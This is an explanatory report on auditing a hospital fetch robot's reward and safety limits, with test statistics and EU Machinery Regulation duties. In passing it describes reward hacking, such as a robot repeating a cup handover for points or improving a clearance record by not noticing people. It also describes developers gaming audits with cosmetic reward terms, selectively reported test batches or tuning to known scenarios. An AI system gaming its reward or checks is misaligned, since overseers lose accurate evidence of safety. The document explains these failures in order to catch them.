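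Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models whose scores they already knew. The rank correlation between the known and rebuilt scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rebuilt and original rewards scored the same answer higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. That is accurate enough to reveal common tendencies, but the remaining pairs could easily include a rare and serious error.

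The labels alone would be weak evidence, since a language model can describe a feature wrongly. The change in the model's behaviour is more convincing. When the researchers penalized the suspicious features and retrained the model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 91% of harmful requests.

However, many rewards can explain the same change in behaviour, so the method does not necessarily recover the one used in training. It also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of reward hacking, so somebody must already know what to look for. Because the method compares two versions of a model, bad behaviour that training left unchanged would have no effect on the reconstructed reward.

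The experiments mainly used a small language model from 2023, and none involved robots. Applying the method to the fetch robot would require recordings from its policy before and after training on people's comparisons. If the policy brushed past people just as often after training as before, the list of features might contain nothing about clearance.

### How separate terms can mislead

Publishing the separate terms gives an auditor strictly more information than publishing their total, because the auditor can add the terms up but can't recover them from the total. The auditor won't necessarily reach a better conclusion, though, because a list of terms can look more complete and precise than it is.

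A term's name may not match what the software measures. Suppose a developer defines clearance as the distance from the centre of the robot's base to the nearest person, and penalizes clearance below 0.5 metres. If the arm reaches 0.8 metres from the centre, the gripper can touch someone while the penalty stays at zero. The auditor could find this by reading the code or measuring the distance independently, but not by looking at a chart. Labels written by a language model may also be inaccurate, whether they describe parts of a reward's code or features of a rebuilt reward.

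Several terms may also measure much the same thing. Suppose the fetch robot squeezes past somebody, gaining 3 points for progress and 3 for saved time, and losing 4 for clearance. Progress and saved time both reward hurrying, so together they outweigh clearance by 6 to 4. An auditor who compares clearance with each of them separately will wrongly think that safety has the most influence. An auditor can also underestimate the weight on safety. If a collision triggers separate penalties for contact, clearance and sudden braking, the robot loses more points than the contact penalty alone.

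Correlated terms are hard to distinguish even when they measure different things. One of the cars in Amitai and colleagues' experiment received its largest reward for driving in the rightmost lane and a smaller one for changing lanes. Participants found its priorities particularly hard to judge until they saw both the bars and the alternative outcomes. Slow driving and good clearance could be just as hard to separate in the fetch robot. The auditor would need situations in which the robot can do one without the other, such as when a person is standing beside a clear, fast route.

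Harms can be missing from the list altogether. In both driving studies, the cars lost 3 points for a crash, but the charts had bars only for speed, lane changes and driving on the right. A participant could have judged every priority correctly without learning anything about how the car weighed a crash. This would matter in an audit, because some of the cars earned 8 points for a lane change, more than the stated penalty for crashing. (A crash also ended the run, so the car lost its future rewards as well.)

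An auditor who has the total reward at each step can detect this kind of omission by subtracting the published terms. In the driving studies, a crash would leave an unexplained −3. But if the designer never put a harm into the reward, the subtraction leaves no remainder. For example, a fetch robot may startle people from behind even though its list of terms is complete and accurate, and nothing in the list would reveal the problem.

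Finally, a developer who knows buyers will look at a particular term has a reason to make it look good. Suppose the published reward includes a "personal space" term, which subtracts 5 points when the robot comes within half a metre of somebody and adds 5 when it moves away. Without discounting, the term adds up to zero in every run that starts and ends at a distance from people, even though the penalty looks substantial. This is a form of potential shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best and gives the robot no lasting reason to keep its distance. Jenner and Gleave's method could remove the term from the display, which would show the auditor how little it does.

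Even a safety term included in good faith can improve without the robot becoming safer. If a developer trains a robot to increase its recorded clearance from people, and the record comes from the robot's own camera, the robot may improve the record by failing to notice people. The best protection is probably to compare the published terms with data the robot never trained on, such as distances measured by a separate camera in the room. A learned cost kept separate from the task reward needs the same comparison, because separating it doesn't guarantee that it measures safety.

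## Auditing a robot's safety specification step by step

Comparing published terms with independent measurements catches one kind of fault, but a full audit needs several other tests, and their order matters. A fault in the reward may take an afternoon to find on paper and months to find by watching the robot. A sensible order of work is:

1. Obtain the specification. This means the reward code and its weights, the discount, the length of a step, the conditions that end a run, and any costs, limits and filter settings. For a learned reward, it also means the reward model, the comparisons and the raters' instructions.
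2. List the harms and match each one to a term or a limit.
3. Test the specification without the robot, by scoring invented or recorded runs.
4. Test the trained policy, one term at a time.
5. Test whether the sensors detect what the limits depend on.
6. After every update, repeat the steps that the change affects.

The auditor should list the harms before reading the reward, because otherwise the designer's terms will tend to shape the list. Nurses and cleaners will probably think of hazards that engineers miss. For the fetch robot, part of the result might look like this:

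| Harm | What covers it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper hits somebody | Penalty of 100 | A nudge costs as much as a hard blow |
| The robot crowds somebody | Limit on average time within half a metre | A few very bad runs can still meet the limit |
| Hot tea spills on a patient | Nothing | No term or limit |
| The robot blocks a bed in an emergency | Nothing | The clearance limit may make this worse, because the robot stops when people gather round it |

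A gap in the list doesn't prove that the robot is dangerous, because something other than the reward may prevent the harm. For example, a lid on the cup may prevent the spill better than any reward could.

### Eight checks on a reward

The checks that Knox and colleagues applied to self-driving cars suit the third step, and most can be done with only the specification. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look.

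| Check | What the auditor looks for | Example for the fetch robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving instead of a result, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A bonus for staying in the middle of the corridor discourages moving aside for a bed |
| 2. Wrong preference order | Two runs that people and the reward rank in opposite orders | Crashing halfway scores 5 and waiting in the dock scores 0 |
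| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A break-even accident rate that people would not accept | Setting out pays even with one collision in 12 trips |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in the trained policy that the reward encourages | The robot takes the cup back and hands it over again for another 10 points |
| 5. Missing attribute | An outcome people care about that no term measures | No term covers spilled tea |
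| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count a bent gripper |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights that the designer adjusted until training went well | The designer cut the clearance weight because the robot kept waiting at doorways |
| 8. Incomplete specification | A missing reward term, discount, step length or ending condition | The file doesn't state whether a collision ends the run |

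The fourth check is part of step four because it needs recordings of the trained policy. The auditor takes a run with the bad behaviour, makes the smallest edit that removes it, and scores both versions with the reward. In the cup example, the original run scores 20 and the edited one 10, so the reward probably encourages the trick.

For the first check, Knox and colleagues recommend that designers define the true reward separately from any hints added to speed up learning, and report both returns. They also allow designers to tune the hints by trial and error, and to change the reward if they watch the robot and realize that the reward measures the wrong thing. The auditor therefore has to ask why each weight changed. Adding a term for blocked doorways because staff complained is reasonable, but cutting the clearance weight to make training easier is not.

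### How the tests depend on the design

If safety is part of one learned reward, the auditor has no safety term to read and can only compare the reward's scores for chosen pairs of runs. The most informative pairs differ in one respect. For example, replaying a delivery in a simulator with the person standing 30 cm closer should lower the score. A run with both a delivery and a collision should score below a run with neither.

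Comparing pairs of runs can also show how the reward trades time against clearance. Suppose a 12-second delivery passes somebody at 0.8 m and a 10-second one passes at 0.3 m. If the two runs score the same, saving two seconds makes up for losing half a metre of clearance, and a nurse can judge whether that is acceptable.

Even if the reward ranks 200 randomly drawn pairs correctly, it could still misrank 1.5% of such pairs. The danger is probably greater than that figure suggests, because training searches for behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour the reward overrates. The auditor also has no limit to use in deciding whether the policy passes.

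A separately learned cost allows three tests:

- Ranking: the cost should rise as the robot gets closer to people.
- Threshold: runs that people call unsafe should fall on the unsafe side of the limit.
- Scale: if the limit applies to an average, a run with 200 steps too close to people should cost about 40 times as much as a run with 5.

The learned cost in the earlier crowd example would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Even a cost that passes all three may miss hazards nobody labelled, and the policy may still exceed the limit.

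An auditor can read an explicit limit directly. The main things to check are its units, which parts of the robot it covers, whether it applies at every step or on average, and what the robot does when no permitted action remains. If a filter enforces the limit, the auditor can replace the learned policy with one that always drives at the nearest person. If the robot still stays within the limit, the filter's protection doesn't depend on the policy behaving well. Bouton and colleagues' shielded car passed a milder version of this test, in which it chose randomly among the permitted actions.

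If the designer enforced the limit only in training, there is no filter to test separately, so the auditor has to count violations in the policy's own runs. In both cases, someone still has to establish that half a metre is the right distance.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the robot completes 3,000 test runs without touching anybody. If each run has the same probability *p* of a contact, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

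$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 runs, the bound is one contact in 1,000 runs. If the hospital makes 50 deliveries a day, that could mean a contact every 20 days. A rate of one in 100,000 would mean a contact every five and a half years, but demonstrating it takes about 300,000 runs without a contact. At 20 seconds per run, that would take one robot 69 days running nonstop.

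Any contacts during the test raise the requirement:

| Contacts in the test | Upper bound after 3,000 runs | Runs needed to show 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 630,000 |

A simulator can produce 300,000 runs quickly, but the bound then applies only to simulated people. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the runs are. If the robot repeats each delivery ten times with the same person in the same corridor, and all ten always turn out alike, 3,000 runs count as only 300 independent runs and the bound is one in 100.

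The auditor also needs a record of every test, including failed ones. A robot that hits somebody once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of completing a batch of 3,000 runs without hitting anyone. If a developer runs 14 such batches and reports only the best, the reported batch has a 51% chance of containing no hits.

The auditor should count the times when staff or the filter intervened, as well as the fetch robot's contacts. Knox and colleagues describe two figures for self-driving cars in California, miles per collision and miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over or the car's autonomous mode switches off. A cautious safety driver who takes over early raises miles per collision but lowers miles per disengagement.

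### What near misses add

A contact test records only whether the robot touched someone during a run. The smallest clearance in the run is more informative, because it distinguishes a robot that never came within a metre of anyone from one that missed somebody by a centimetre. In this invented example, the auditor counts how many of the 3,000 runs had the robot come within various distances of a person, excluding handovers.

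| Smallest clearance | Runs out of 3,000 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m | 300 |
| Below 0.4 m | 60 |
| Below 0.3 m | 12 |

Each 10 cm reduces the count to a fifth. If this pattern continued for the remaining 30 cm, we would expect 12 ÷ 125, or about 0.1, contacts in 3,000 runs. That is one contact in 31,000 runs, a much lower rate than the clean record alone could support.

The estimate depends heavily on the last 30 cm, where there is little data. If each 10 cm reduced the count only to a third, the rate would be one in 6,750. The extrapolation also assumes that contacts have the same causes as near misses. Suppose the near misses happen because the robot cuts corners, but the robot also fails to detect one person in 5,000 and hits them. That failure alone would cause over six times as many contacts as estimated. If each run involved one person, 3,000 runs would have a 55% chance of including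 no such failure.

Near misses are more useful for comparing versions and finding weaknesses than for proving a contact rate. The auditor should measure them with equipment other than the robot's own sensors.

### A release decision

A developer wants to replace version 1 of the policy with version 2. The auditor tests both in the same 2,000 simulated deliveries. The reward subtracts 1 point for each step within half a metre of a person. Apart from handovers, the hospital allows at most 2% of runs to come that close.

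| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 90.1 | 95.0 |
| Energy | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Clearance | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Mean return | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Mean smallest clearance | 1.10 m | 1.15 m |
| Mean of the lowest 5% of clearances | 0.55 m | 0.35 m |
| Runs within half a metre | 20 (1%) | 100 (5%) |
| Contacts | 0 | 0 |

Version 2 has a 5% higher return. Its average clearance is also slightly better, because it gives people more room in open corridors, but its closest passes are much closer. At 1.0 m/s, the robot from the separation example needs 0.25 m to stop for a person standing still. A gap of 0.35 m leaves 10 cm, and the error in the person's measured position could be that large.

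The lack of contacts doesn't show which version is better, since 2,000 runs without contact are compatible with a contact rate of about one in 670 runs for either version. The return doesn't show this either, because it depends on the weight. Version 1 would have the higher return if the penalty for each step too close were more than 5.4 points. Version 2 fails the hospital's rule, which doesn't depend on the weight.

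The developer should therefore keep version 1 in service while the auditor looks at the 100 closest runs. If most of them took place in doorways, the developer could reduce the robot's speed there or retrain it with a stricter limit, then repeat the test.

### Sensors and updates

In the fifth step, the auditor compares the robot's estimated distances with those from a separate system, such as motion capture in a test room. The test should include wheelchairs, child-sized dummies, and figures lying on the floor or half hidden by a curtain. The auditor records the error, the delay and the share of people the robot missed. If the designer allowed for an error of 10 cm and the auditor often finds 20 cm, the robot isn't keeping the clearance in its specification.

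The auditor should also create faults, for example by covering a camera or delaying its images by 0.2 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 32 cm in that time. The robot should detect the fault and slow down or stop.

The sixth step deals with updates, because a clean record applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Retraining can change a neural network's response to any situation, so 300,000 clean runs with the old policy don't establish the same rate for the new one. Evidence about a filter carries over more easily if the filter hasn't changed and has already worked against a policy that drives at people. This is a considerable advantage for developers who update often.

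A new reward weight requires repeating steps three and four, and a new camera requires repeating step five. A longer gripper affects nearly every step because it changes the clearance. The auditor should also keep some test scenarios secret, since a developer who knows them all can tune the robot to pass.

### What makers must document

European law will soon require makers to keep much of this evidence, although mainly for the authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It would probably cover the fetch robot in a hospital, but it excludes some household appliances, so a home version may fall outside it. The maker's technical file must include:

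- a risk assessment that covers foreseeable misuse, with the protective measures for each requirement and any remaining risks;
- the results of tests and design calculations;
- where sensor data controls the safety of an autonomous machine, a description, where appropriate, of the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker developed and tested it;
- the source code or logic of safety-related software, if a national authority gives reasons for needing it to check compliance.

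The file doesn't have to contain the reward function, although the description of how the maker developed the system could reasonably include it. The Regulation also covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine, so startling people belongs on the auditor's list of harms.

Control systems must log which versions of the safety software the maker has uploaded, and keep each record for five years. For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, makers must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. Both logs are only for showing an authority that the machine complies. A hospital that wants to see them, or the reward, should ask for access in the purchase contract. Makers do have to tell users about remaining risks and, where applicable, design the machine so that users can test its safety functions.

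ISO 10218 gives more detail for factory robots. Its first part, on the robot itself, includes a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance (ISO, 2025). Its second part, on complete installations, includes a binding annex on how reliably safety functions must perform and a section on verifying their settings (ISO, 2025). The first part now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

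*The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that designers can either accept a default reliability level for each function or justify another with a fuller, documented risk assessment. These standards don't cover the fetch robot, so they serve only as a guide for it.

UL 4600, an American safety-case standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a structured argument from the maker, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It doesn't set a pass mark such as one contact in 100,000 runs. The audit steps would supply much of the evidence, but the maker still has to argue that the list of harms is complete and the chosen limits are low enough. Standards also give designers little help with the reward. Abouelazm and colleagues found that neither of the two main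 safety standards for road vehicles defines safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward.

### Whether a learned reward can be a safety function

Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety function serves to carry out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. Neither a learned reward nor a limit enforced only in training seems to qualify, because neither normally plays a part once training ends. A safety function would therefore have to run on the finished robot. It could be a filter, or the trained policy if the maker relies on it to protect people.

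A maker who relied on the policy would have trouble documenting it, because the risk assessment must establish the limits of each safety function and a policy trained on a single learned reward has no stated limit. The Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including those the machine makes while learning, if the changes could create a hazard. A robot waiter could learn to stay further from a diner who wants more space, but it would not be allowed to learn to reduce a protective distance if that could create a hazard.

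Reliability would also be hard to show. The default for a protective stop is performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the calculation above, showing this through testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot. Engineers normally calculate the rate from the failure rates of components such as sensors and relays, but this doesn't estimate how often a working neural network will misjudge a person.

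Machine learning can also trigger an outside assessment. The Regulation's higher-risk categories include machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, must be involved for these systems. The maker must also report later changes that may affect compliance and get additional approval for them.

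It is unclear whether a policy that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define the term, and that most machine-learning systems in use stop learning before sale. Official guidance may help, but as of October 2026 the group drafting it had not fully approved the chapter on AI-based safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

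In July 2026 the European Union decided to put the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying them through its AI Act. The European Commission must write these rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

For now, the easiest design to defend is probably one that uses a fixed filter with a stated limit as the safety function and a learned reward to guide the robot's behaviour within that limit. If the filter uses a neural network to find people, the safety case still includes machine learning. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.
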